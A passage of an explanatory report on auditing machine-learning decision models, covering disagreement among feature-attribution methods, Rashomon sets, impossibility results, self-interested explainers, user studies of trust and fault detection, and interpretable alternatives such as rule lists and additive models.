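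The researchers then compared six methods on real data: LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. On a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, agreement depended on whether the inputs were regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, applied to regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods applied to single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

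At least some of the disagreement must arise because the methods correctly measure different things. They disagreed even about logistic regression, where the gradient is easy to calculate, and on the COMPAS data Krishna and colleagues had computed the Shapley values exactly. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complicated models are harder to explain, so each method goes wrong in its own way. That may account for part of the disagreement.

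Practitioners had no good way of telling these cases apart. In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations. Those who favored one explanation often did so because they thought its method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or because the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition would have been unreliable in the pneumonia project, where the model really had learned the surprising pattern for asthma. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The first two groups, 12 people in total, account for the paper's headline figure that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no method at all.

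*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree about a model when they train it. That could spare users some confusion, but agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either gives a supervisor the information they need. For the toy lender's scores, SHAP and average absolute change after shuffling rank the inputs identically, with the address last.

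All of this evidence concerns individual explanations, but dataset-level rankings can conflict for the same reason, as they do for the toy lender. If methods that measure the same thing still conflict, analysts can change the disputed input and rerun the model.

### Equally accurate models

Retraining can also change the explanation. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known weighted sum of four independent inputs, then trained five kinds of model that all predicted the scores with low error. SHAP ranked credit inquiries first and credit history second for every model, but for two of the five it reversed the last two inputs, delinquencies and credit utilisation. This reversal is minor because their true values were close, at 24 and 25. Models can differ much more when inputs carry overlapping information.

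Fisher and colleagues measure how much room there is. They start with a class of possible models, such as all weighted sums of certain inputs, and a reference model whose accuracy sets the standard. The models in the class that are nearly as accurate form a "Rashomon set", named after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Model class reliance is the range of reliance on an input within that set:

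model class reliance = [smallest MR(f), largest MR(f)], over all models f in the class with error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε

MR(f) is model reliance, which is the model's error after scrambling the input divided by its error before. ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate.

The postcode flag that matches a recent move for every applicant makes a small example. Suppose the toy lender's scores are exactly right, and consider every model of the form

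0.10 + 0.20M + 0.10L + aA + b × flag

where a and b are zero or more and add up to 0.50. All these models give every applicant the same score. Their average squared error is 0.175, because even a correct probability leaves it uncertain who will default. Scrambling the address input adds 0.0392 × a² to the error. If a is 0, reliance on the address is 1, meaning none. If a is 0.50, the error rises by 0.0098 and reliance is 1.06. With no tolerance for extra error, model class reliance therefore runs from 1 to 1.06. The records can't narrow this range, but running the lender's own model would settle the matter.

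We can therefore say what a deployed model uses even when there are several answers to what predicts default. A company answering for its decisions should explain what its own model uses. It can't excuse a rule about recent moves by pointing out that another model wouldn't have used it. If anything, the other model helps Dana, because she can ask why the lender didn't choose it.

But the tolerance needs to be chosen carefully, because two models with similar average error can produce very different lending policies. In their examples, Fisher and colleagues allow about 10% more error than the reference model. If the toy lender dropped both A and the flag, its best formula would be 0.11 + 0.20M + 0.10L, and its error would rise by only 2.8%. That model would count as nearly as good, yet it would lend to everyone, including 20 recent movers of whom about 15 would default.

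Fisher and colleagues also used the range to study COMPAS without access to the model itself. Using the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, they considered a flexible class of models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Among the models that predicted the score well, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, so scrambling both would raise a good model's error by at most 56%. Reliance on age, earlier offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They conclude that race, sex and their proxies play at most a modest part in the score.

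Their conclusion assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. Outsiders can't check this assumption, and Tan and colleagues' trouble copying COMPAS from the same county's records is a reason to doubt it. Simulations by Fisher and colleagues give another reason. Their intervals usually contained the true reliance when the class was only moderately wrong about the shape of the relationship, but not when it was badly wrong. The range is also hard to compute for complicated models, and Fisher and colleagues describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

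### Averaging over many models

Some researchers combine the good models instead of reporting a range. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) measures an input's importance across all the models in a Rashomon set, and warns that existing importance measures for such sets are unstable.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some instability is unavoidable. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

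- faithful: if a model relies more on one input than on another, the ranking puts that input higher
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce
- complete: the ranking has no ties

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these inputs above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore wrong about one of the models. This is the whole proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. The situation seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

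The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. An analyst trains at least 25 models that differ only in their random seed, computes each input's mean absolute SHAP score for every model, and averages those scores across the models, which leaves interchangeable inputs tied.

The tie between A and the flag makes sense for a scientist studying what predicts default, but it can misdescribe a lender's model. Suppose half of the retrained models rely only on A and the other half only on the flag. DASH would give each input 0.0098, although the lender's model gives A 0.0196 and the flag nothing. Caraker and colleagues stress that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, so the explanation describes an average of models, most of which the lender never used to make decisions.

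They also go too far in calling SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination "a coin flip across training seeds". An auditor examining last year's refusals is studying one model, which nobody retrains during the audit. Their warning does apply when someone assumes that a finding about one version holds for the next. If an agency retrains its model every year, a proxy could drop down the ranking one year and return the next without any change in policy, so the auditor has to repeat the audit after each retraining.

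Li also aggregates explanations, but these are written in words. One language-model agent writes explanations, a second uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions until the prediction error settles. The final explanation combines a set of explanations that perform about equally well. Li defines fidelity as closeness to the true relationships in the data, so an explanation could score highly without describing the model a lender uses. The method may be a good way to improve predictions, but a court couldn't use it to find out why a particular system refused someone.

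### What the impossibility theorems cover

Even with one model and one method, attribution scores may not be enough to answer an analyst's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if a person's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and a baseline average. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

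The theorem concerns how a model's output changes near one case when one input changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise, lower or not affect an applicant's risk score. If the model could be complicated enough, no rule that uses only the attribution scores is guaranteed to detect a behaviour, such as the score rising, better than guessing. The rule's worst-case chance of recognising the behaviour when it is present and its worst-case chance of ruling it out when it is absent add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

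To see why, suppose a model scores people only on the number of months at their address. A person's SHAP score is then the model's output for them minus the average output. If Dana's score is +0.49 at eight months, it would be the same whether the output was rising or falling at that point. The proof extends this idea to many inputs by holding the model fixed near the person and varying it elsewhere until the attribution score reaches any chosen value.

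The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the case, that the baseline includes people outside that neighbourhood, and that the model could take a wide range of shapes elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet the last condition, but a weighted sum such as the toy lender's does not, and most attribution methods describe weighted sums correctly. The theorem as stated does not cover ensembles of decision trees, which many lenders use, because their outputs change in steps, although a similar argument may well apply to them.

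Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst case needn't be typical. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether attribution scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

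These results don't directly cover dataset-level summaries. Bilodeau and colleagues distinguish the methods they study from "global" ones, and their theorem doesn't apply to permutation importance or effect curves, which don't divide up a single person's output. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP score is built from the scores they criticise, but it measures their average size across a dataset. Citing the theorem as proof that such a ranking is no better than chance would be a mistake, as would using the ranking to tell a group of applicants which way to change their incomes.

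A low SHAP ranking does not guarantee that a model hardly uses an input. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show this with a two-input model in which one input scores exactly zero for every person in the data, although changing it among those people changes the output. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of inputs that nobody in the data has, and the outputs there can cancel out the real effect.

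They also offer a simple fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP scores and averaging their sizes. If an input's score is then zero for every possible combination of values, the model's output doesn't depend on that input, and a small average guarantees that removing the input would have little effect. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, even when it estimates the true Shapley values poorly. A supervisor who is told that a model barely uses a sensitive input should ask for scores computed this way.

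The repair has two drawbacks. First, shuffled data includes people who could not exist, and an input's high score might come only from them. Second, an input with a small effect on the score can still decide the outcome. The toy lender's inputs are independent, so the repair leaves the address input's low score unchanged, even though dropping that input would eliminate every refusal.

For questions about a single input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. One of their examples asks whether changing any one of ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The lender could do this easily, but Dana can't run the model at all.

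### When the explainer has something to lose

Both analysts so far have wanted the right answer. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that this is normal when developers are debugging a model but much less common when a bank explains why it refused an applicant. The bank expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has little reason to reveal how its system works. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recounts research showing that explanations can look faithful and still hide discrimination.

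Bordt and colleagues argue that many different post-hoc explanations fit the same decision, and that the decision itself doesn't show which one is true. Whoever provides the explanation can therefore pick a convenient one without anyone noticing. They add that checking doesn't help much, because an examiner can usually confirm only that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't achieve the aims of transparency laws.

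Their argument is about individual explanations, but the first two steps apply at least as strongly to summaries. The toy lender can choose among several correct rankings, some of which hide its address rule.

Opposed interests don't always lead to this, however. Amsterdam tested its own welfare model for bias and cancelled it when the results were poor. Public bodies may have more reason to find faults in their models than a lender defending a lawsuit does. But a supervisor can't tell in advance which kind of organisation is providing the summary, so it is reasonable to plan for the worse kind.

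The last step is weaker. An examiner who already suspects a particular input, such as gender, can change it and count the decisions that change, without needing an attribution score. But with hundreds of inputs, as in Rotterdam, an examiner may need a summary to decide what to test. Explaining and testing also overlap, since an effect curve is just the average result of running the model with one input changed. Bordt and colleagues show that the party under scrutiny shouldn't choose the explanation. The same method is much more trustworthy if the examiner chooses and runs it.

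### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest protection is to fix the method, the reference data and the model version before anyone sees a result. This stops the lender from computing ten rankings and publishing the best. But the lender could still commit in advance to a ranking that hides its address rule, so the supervisor should write the specification. Unexpected results may justify further analysis, as long as the analysts report which parts they added later.

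If the auditor does the computation, no one has to trust the lender's arithmetic. The auditor can also try a second method or another group when a result looks odd. But an auditor hired by the lender has an interest in being hired again, and even an independent one works from records that the lender supplies. Lighthouse, for example, had extensive access in Rotterdam but never got the results of the city's past investigations.

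How much an auditor can do depends on the kind of access they have, and the legal right to that access varies by country and by who is asking.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|
| Past inputs and decisions | Refusal rates by group, and surrogates that may name the wrong inputs |
| The same, plus permission to run the model | SHAP scores, shuffling tests, effect curves and direct tests of one input |
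| The same, plus recorded outcomes | Measures based on error, such as SAGE |
| The same, plus training data and code | Retrained models, and how much the explanation varies between them |

Letting the auditor run the model is the most valuable step for accountability, because the auditor can then distinguish what the model uses from what is merely correlated with it. The auditor still has to confirm that this model made the decisions. One check is to run it on past applications and compare the results with the recorded scores. If 1,000 randomly chosen applications all match, the 95% upper confidence limit on the mismatch rate among similar applicants is about 0.3%. This doesn't rule out mismatches for kinds of applicants missing from the records.

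Companies often refuse such access to protect trade secrets. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a way to check an explanation while keeping the model confidential. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one set of model weights and explanation settings without revealing the weights. Each explanation then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically guarantees that the company computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, using an algorithm specified beforehand, and reveals nothing else.

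This proof would settle a dispute over whether the lender had swapped models or miscalculated. It is designed for explanations to individual customers, so a dataset-level version would also have to prove that the reference data included everyone it should, such as the applicants the lender refused. The proof can't show that the specified algorithm answers the right question.

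## Testing whether people judge a model better with the explanation

An auditor may compute a summary honestly, from the right model and cases, but it won't help if the supervisor who reads it overlooks the rule about recent moves. Experiments can test whether summaries help readers, but they measure several different outcomes, and people often treat success on one as success on another.

### Four outcomes

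| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What it would mean for the toy lender's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of clarity or usefulness | The supervisor likes the ranking |
| Trust | Ratings of confidence, or willingness to accept a decision | The supervisor feels confident in the model |
| Correct prediction of the model | Guesses at the model's output for new cases | The supervisor can tell whom the lender will refuse |
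| Detection of a fault | Whether people find a known mistake | The supervisor notices that a recent move decides every refusal, and questions it |

Success on the first three doesn't guarantee success on the fourth. A supervisor who believed the lender approves everyone would predict 98% of its decisions correctly but miss every refusal.

Researchers have often made users' trust their goal. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace this to a 2016 programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose main aim was users' trust. They distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence, from reliance, which is depending on a system in practice because it performs consistently. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) finds that studies of non-experts typically measure how well people do a task, whether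 they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it.

Other studies mainly measure satisfaction. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten novices and ten experts used permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP in a no-code program. The study aimed to measure how usable the program was and how satisfied people were with its explanations. This information helps a software designer, but a supervisor could be satisfied with a ranking that hides the address rule.

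### Overconfident readers

Even data scientists misread these tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists looking for common problems in data and models, and surveyed 197. The study tested SHAP and a readable model made of a separate curve for each input. Participants tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a technical reviewer has understood a chart, though the study doesn't establish that participants would have found more problems without the tools.

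People can also overestimate how well they understand a model. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), by Chromik and colleagues, tested for this "illusion of explanatory depth" in a moderated study with 40 people and an online one with 107. The participants, who had no technical background, used SHAP explanations of individual predictions to work out how a model behaved overall. They rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested it. An organisation that only asks reviewers whether they understood a summary will therefore probably get overly optimistic answers.

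### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this question by showing 3,800 people a model that predicted New York apartment prices as a weighted sum. Some participants saw a version with two inputs and others saw one with eight. Within each version, only some saw the weights. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the presentation could account for differences between groups.

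In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of 12 apartments. Some had no model to help them. The others guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of a two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model with hidden weights, although both groups would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions. Those who saw the two-input model's weights reported more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, which shows that stated trust can differ from behaviour.

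The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out why. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price before learning about the model, showing the weights no longer significantly affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the last experiment, about half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Once again, people who saw the weights corrected the model less, but only if they had not seen the warning. The researchers conclude that the extra numbers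 probably distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

This is a strong reason not to expect caseworkers to catch more errors when a description of the whole model is put beside each case. It is weaker evidence about supervisors, who judge the model rather than individual cases. Although the formula hindered people who were pricing apartments, it helped the researchers find a fault in the model. They invented the three-bathroom apartment after noticing from the weights that the model valued bathrooms too highly.

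### Explaining the model or the case

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They trained a logistic regression on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with race as an input, and a second version on data they had processed to reduce racial bias. They then assigned 160 online workers to one of the two models and one of four explanations:

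- the weight of each input, shown as a string of plus or minus signs (whole model)
- the share of people in the training data, for each category such as an age group, whose outcome matched the prediction (whole model)
- the changes to a defendant's record that would reverse the prediction (one case)
- the outcomes of identical or similar past defendants (one case)

Each participant judged six defendants and rated the fairness of the software from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race could reverse the original model's prediction. Participants rated the original model as less fair than the corrected one. They also rated these race-sensitive cases as less fair than the others, and explanations of individual predictions widened that gap. Learning what would reverse a prediction exposed the race-sensitive cases better than seeing the model's weights (p = 0.02).

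The choice of cases favoured individual explanations. Only 23 of roughly 1,000 test cases were race-sensitive, but they made up a third of the cases each participant saw. Someone who drew six cases at random would have about a one in eight chance of seeing a race-sensitive one, whereas the whole-model explanation always shows the weight on race. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the four explanations helped people notice the bias.

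Fairness ratings are an imperfect measure of whether people detect bias, because they depend on the reader's values. About a third of participants considered the use of race fair or neutral, and this group didn't rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one. Participants' general attitude to machine learning also affected their ratings, more so when they saw the model's weights than when they saw similar past cases. The same summary may therefore reassure a supervisor who already trusts the lender and alarm a critic.

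*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that adding a global explanation to individual ones improved understanding or reduced excessive trust in some studies, but only gave people more work in others. It helped in tasks such as judging the risk of reoffending, where people wanted to know how each variable affected the result, but not in tasks where they could check a prediction by reading the text it was based on. Lending resembles the first kind of task, since nobody can check a default risk by rereading an application.

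The experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations the GDPR requires, said that a global SHAP plot didn't help them understand, was misleading, and was unsuitable for exercising individual rights. One couldn't see how to use it to argue that a person was creditworthy. Their comments support Górski's complaint that technical explanations fail to give people usable reasons. But the experts were judging a summary by whether it helps someone exercise individual rights, and Dana would need an individual explanation for that. We can't tell from their comments whether the plot would help a supervisor find more of the model's faults.

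### More trust and fewer appeals

Explanations can change what people do about a decision even if they don't help anyone judge it. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

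| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | How the AI works | How it reached this recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

People's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Feeling respected by the court was the strongest reason, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

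Other experiments had similar results. In *Rejected by an AI?*, a study of job applicants, an explanation raised the fairness rating of an AI's rejection process from 1.70 to 2.10, almost the same as the rating for a human who gave no explanation (2.12). In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap.

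Fewer appeals are desirable when the court has decided correctly, because the losing side avoids a pointless expense and may accept the outcome more easily, but they are a risk when the decision is wrong. The general explanation lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, although a description of how an AI works gives a person little evidence about whether it was right in their case.

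Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unfavourable decisions are wrong, and that an appeal always corrects a wrong decision. If explanations cut the share of people who appeal from 50% to 40%, both among those with a good case and among those without one, the court will see only that appeals have fallen by a fifth. There will be 90 fewer pointless appeals, but ten more people will be left with a wrong decision.

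*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a decision: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. The Dublin results suggest that an explanation can make people feel respected while making them less likely to get an error corrected. The reported results don't compare the explanation's effect on appeals against correct and wrong decisions. A better experiment would give some participants a correct decision and others a wrong one, with clues in the file that reveal the mistake. A good explanation should reduce appeals against the correct decisions but not the wrong ones.

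One recent experiment measured whether people caught a language model's mistakes, though it tested explanations of single answers. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen, Kraus and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of the model's errors when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only an estimate of how likely it was to be right. The differences among the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so this is weak evidence that explanations do harm, but it is a good reason to compare explanations with simpler kinds of support.

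### Planting faults to test a summary

An organisation can find out whether a summary helps its own reviewers by hiding known faults in models and counting how many they find:

1. List the faults that matter most, such as information the model won't have in real use, an effect in the wrong direction (like the one for asthma), or a harsh rule for a small group.
2. Build several models, plant one fault in each of some of them, and leave the rest alone. Run them all to confirm that the planted faults work.
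3. Recruit the people who would do the real reviews and divide them at random into two groups. Give both groups the usual performance figures, such as accuracy and error rates, and give one group the summary as well.
4. Show each reviewer a mixture of faulty and clean models without revealing how many are faulty. Ask whether they would approve each model and, if not, exactly what is wrong with it.
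5. Count a detection only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault. Count a false alarm if they reject a clean model, after checking that they haven't found a real fault that nobody planted.

A third group could get the summary alone, to test whether it can replace the performance figures.

The false alarms are essential. The AReS user study counted how many people detected a racial bias, but someone who calls every model biased would score 100%. Suppose an organisation's test gave these results:

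| | Figures only | Figures and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models detected | 30% | 60% |
| Clean models rejected | 10% | 40% |

The summary raised the detection rate from 30% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 40%. Because both rose by 30 points, it may simply have made reviewers more suspicious. If ten in every 100 real models are faulty, reviewers with the summary would catch six instead of three, but wrongly reject 36 clean models instead of nine. Using the summary would then be worthwhile only if missing a fault does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

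Small tests can detect only large improvements. If each reviewer judges one faulty model, the test needs about 100 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who judge it correctly, but only about 20 to detect a rise from 30% to 80%. Having each person judge several models helps, but less than recruiting more people, because a careless reviewer is likely to misjudge several of them.

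The test should use the exact summary the organisation plans to rely on. Suppose the toy lender's address rule is the planted fault, and the clean model ignores addresses. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP score would put the address input last for both models, so many reviewers would probably approve both. An effect curve for refusals would jump for the faulty model and stay flat for the clean one, a difference that would be hard to miss.

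The choice of participants also matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues complain that researchers have tested most explanation methods on benchmark problems, with users recruited from services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, rather than in real public agencies. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't judges. A welfare office should test explanations with its own reviewers, under the time pressure they normally face.

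Even then, people who know that they are in a test will look harder than usual. With the reviewers' general consent, an organisation could occasionally include a faulty model in their ordinary work, as long as nobody could deploy it by mistake. Faults that nobody has thought of, like the unknown patterns that worried the pneumonia researchers, are harder to plant. Asking outsiders to choose some of the faults would help, since they may think of problems that the developers would not.

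## Using an interpretable model or testing outcomes instead

A summary of a model is of little use if it doesn't help reviewers find faults, but an organisation can also check for faults without one. It can replace a black-box model with one that people can understand, or keep the black box and measure its decisions, as economists have long done when testing employers for discrimination.

### Three rules against 130 facts

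Rudin's complaint that nobody can trust an imperfect copy in any single case matters more if there is a better option. She argues that there usually is one for structured data, in which each column holds a meaningful fact, such as someone's age. With such data, she says, complex models and much simpler ones often don't differ significantly in accuracy once analysts have prepared the data properly.

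Her main example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced these rules from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
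4. In all other cases, predict no arrest.

On the county's data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS and makes both kinds of mistake at similar rates. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, while the list needs three. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of three-item forms.

The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age with the same record. A defence lawyer can see this and object, although being able to read the list doesn't make it fair. A judge can also see that the list doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

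However, COMPAS is a weak baseline. Experts designed it by hand, so a list that matches its accuracy may still be less accurate than the best machine-learning models. Rudin partly addresses this by citing studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

CORELS finds the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

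where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS can prove that no other list does better, and it took less than a minute on the Broward data. Ordinary tree-building algorithms add one condition at a time without looking for the best overall combination. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

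This penalty on length can make the algorithm leave out rules that matter for small groups. Suppose the toy lender's scores are exactly right. Predicting that everyone will repay is wrong for 26% of applicants, and adding the rule "recent movers will default" lowers the error to 25%. With λ at 0.02, the algorithm would leave that rule out, although 15 of the 20 recent movers would default.

### Models that show everything they do

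A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input i, and g puts the prediction y on a suitable scale, such as log-odds. The toy lender's formula is a very simple additive model in which every curve is a single step. The curve for time at an address shows how the model uses that input. Nothing else in the formula depends on the input, so the curve holds for every possible applicant, whereas an effect curve for a black box is only an average.

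*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), an early large-scale comparison of ways to fit additive models, explains that these models are more accurate than simple weighted sums because their curves can take any shape, but stay readable because the inputs don't interact. Later versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which appear as heat maps. The pneumonia model had ten such terms.

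Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the fitted shapes in these charts are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative uses 15 terms, each shaped like a single hill or valley over a pair of inputs. In a test on bicycle rentals, the typical error was 142 for linear regression, 100 for a leading additive model without pairs, 49 for the same kind of model with pairs, and 66 for Koike's model. Pairs made little difference in predicting high incomes, where the AUC was 0.928 without them and 0.929 with them. The accuracy lost by using a readable form therefore depends on whether the inputs interact.

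A sparse decision tree shows its behaviour as a short set of paths. Each person answers a few questions and receives the prediction at the end of their path. A tree with eight endpoints has eight rules that together cover every possible person, including people unlike anyone in the data. GOSDT, a modern algorithm, searches for a provably optimal tree, as CORELS does for rule lists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GOSDT usually produces smaller trees than the standard method.

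Even a fully readable model doesn't show how often each part of it applies. The CORELS list, for example, doesn't show whether its rule about young men accounts for most of the predicted arrests or hardly any. A supervisor therefore still needs a count beside each rule or curve. These counts are a small dataset-level summary, but they accompany an exact description of the model.

### Whether accuracy suffers

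Some of Rudin's evidence comes from her own projects. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved performance far more than changing the algorithm did. She also describes a 2018 competition, sponsored by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants were told to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize.

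An independent study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 training runs. A review of hardware for interpretable AI, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), likewise describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially when the dataset is small.

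The simplest models, though, are clearly less accurate. *TabArena* (2025) gives each method in its benchmark an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. After tuning, linear models scored 919 and CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 1,489, a gap that means CatBoost should win about 96% of the time. On average, the best method's error on a dataset was 31% lower than the linear model's and 8% lower than CatBoost's. The newest methods are further ahead. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports a ranking on 51 datasets in which EXAONE-Tabular, one of a new class of large pretrained models for tables, came first with 1,850, compared with 1,468 for CatBoost and 1,033 for linear models.

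The type of interpretable model can matter as much as the decision to use one. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores between 0 and 1 that reward a model for classifying every category well. Three of its seven datasets show very different patterns:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| CA | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

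Logistic regression nearly matches the black box on CR. It fails badly on CA, where a decision tree does well. Neither model comes close to the black box on GE.

It is hard to know in advance which pattern a new dataset will follow. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In the 79 that required a yes-or-no prediction, they found no stable ranking of the methods, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't reliably indicate which would do best. An organisation therefore has to try several interpretable methods before concluding that it needs a black box. That takes computing time, since the methods that explicitly aim for short models took significantly longer to train.

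*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) provides the most relevant recent evidence on credit. It used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792, a difference that would matter to a lender. But logistic regression was the only interpretable benchmark, so an additive model with pairwise interactions might have closed some of the gap.

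In the benchmarks, interpretable models often come close to the best black box but sometimes don't, so Rudin's claim that tabular problems "do not benefit from complex models", made in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a written statement for the US Senate, is too strong for 2026. The benchmarks are compatible with her more modest theoretical argument that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This is most plausible for uncertain outcomes such as reoffending, where even the best model makes many mistakes. Because the result could go either way, both kinds of model should be tested on the data in question.

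### Secrecy, images and long lists of rules

Rudin sees commercial incentives as the biggest obstacle to using interpretable models. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could calculate the predictions themselves from an index card. Companies that want to keep their models secret also have a reason to make them complicated, because outsiders could reconstruct a simple model from its outputs.

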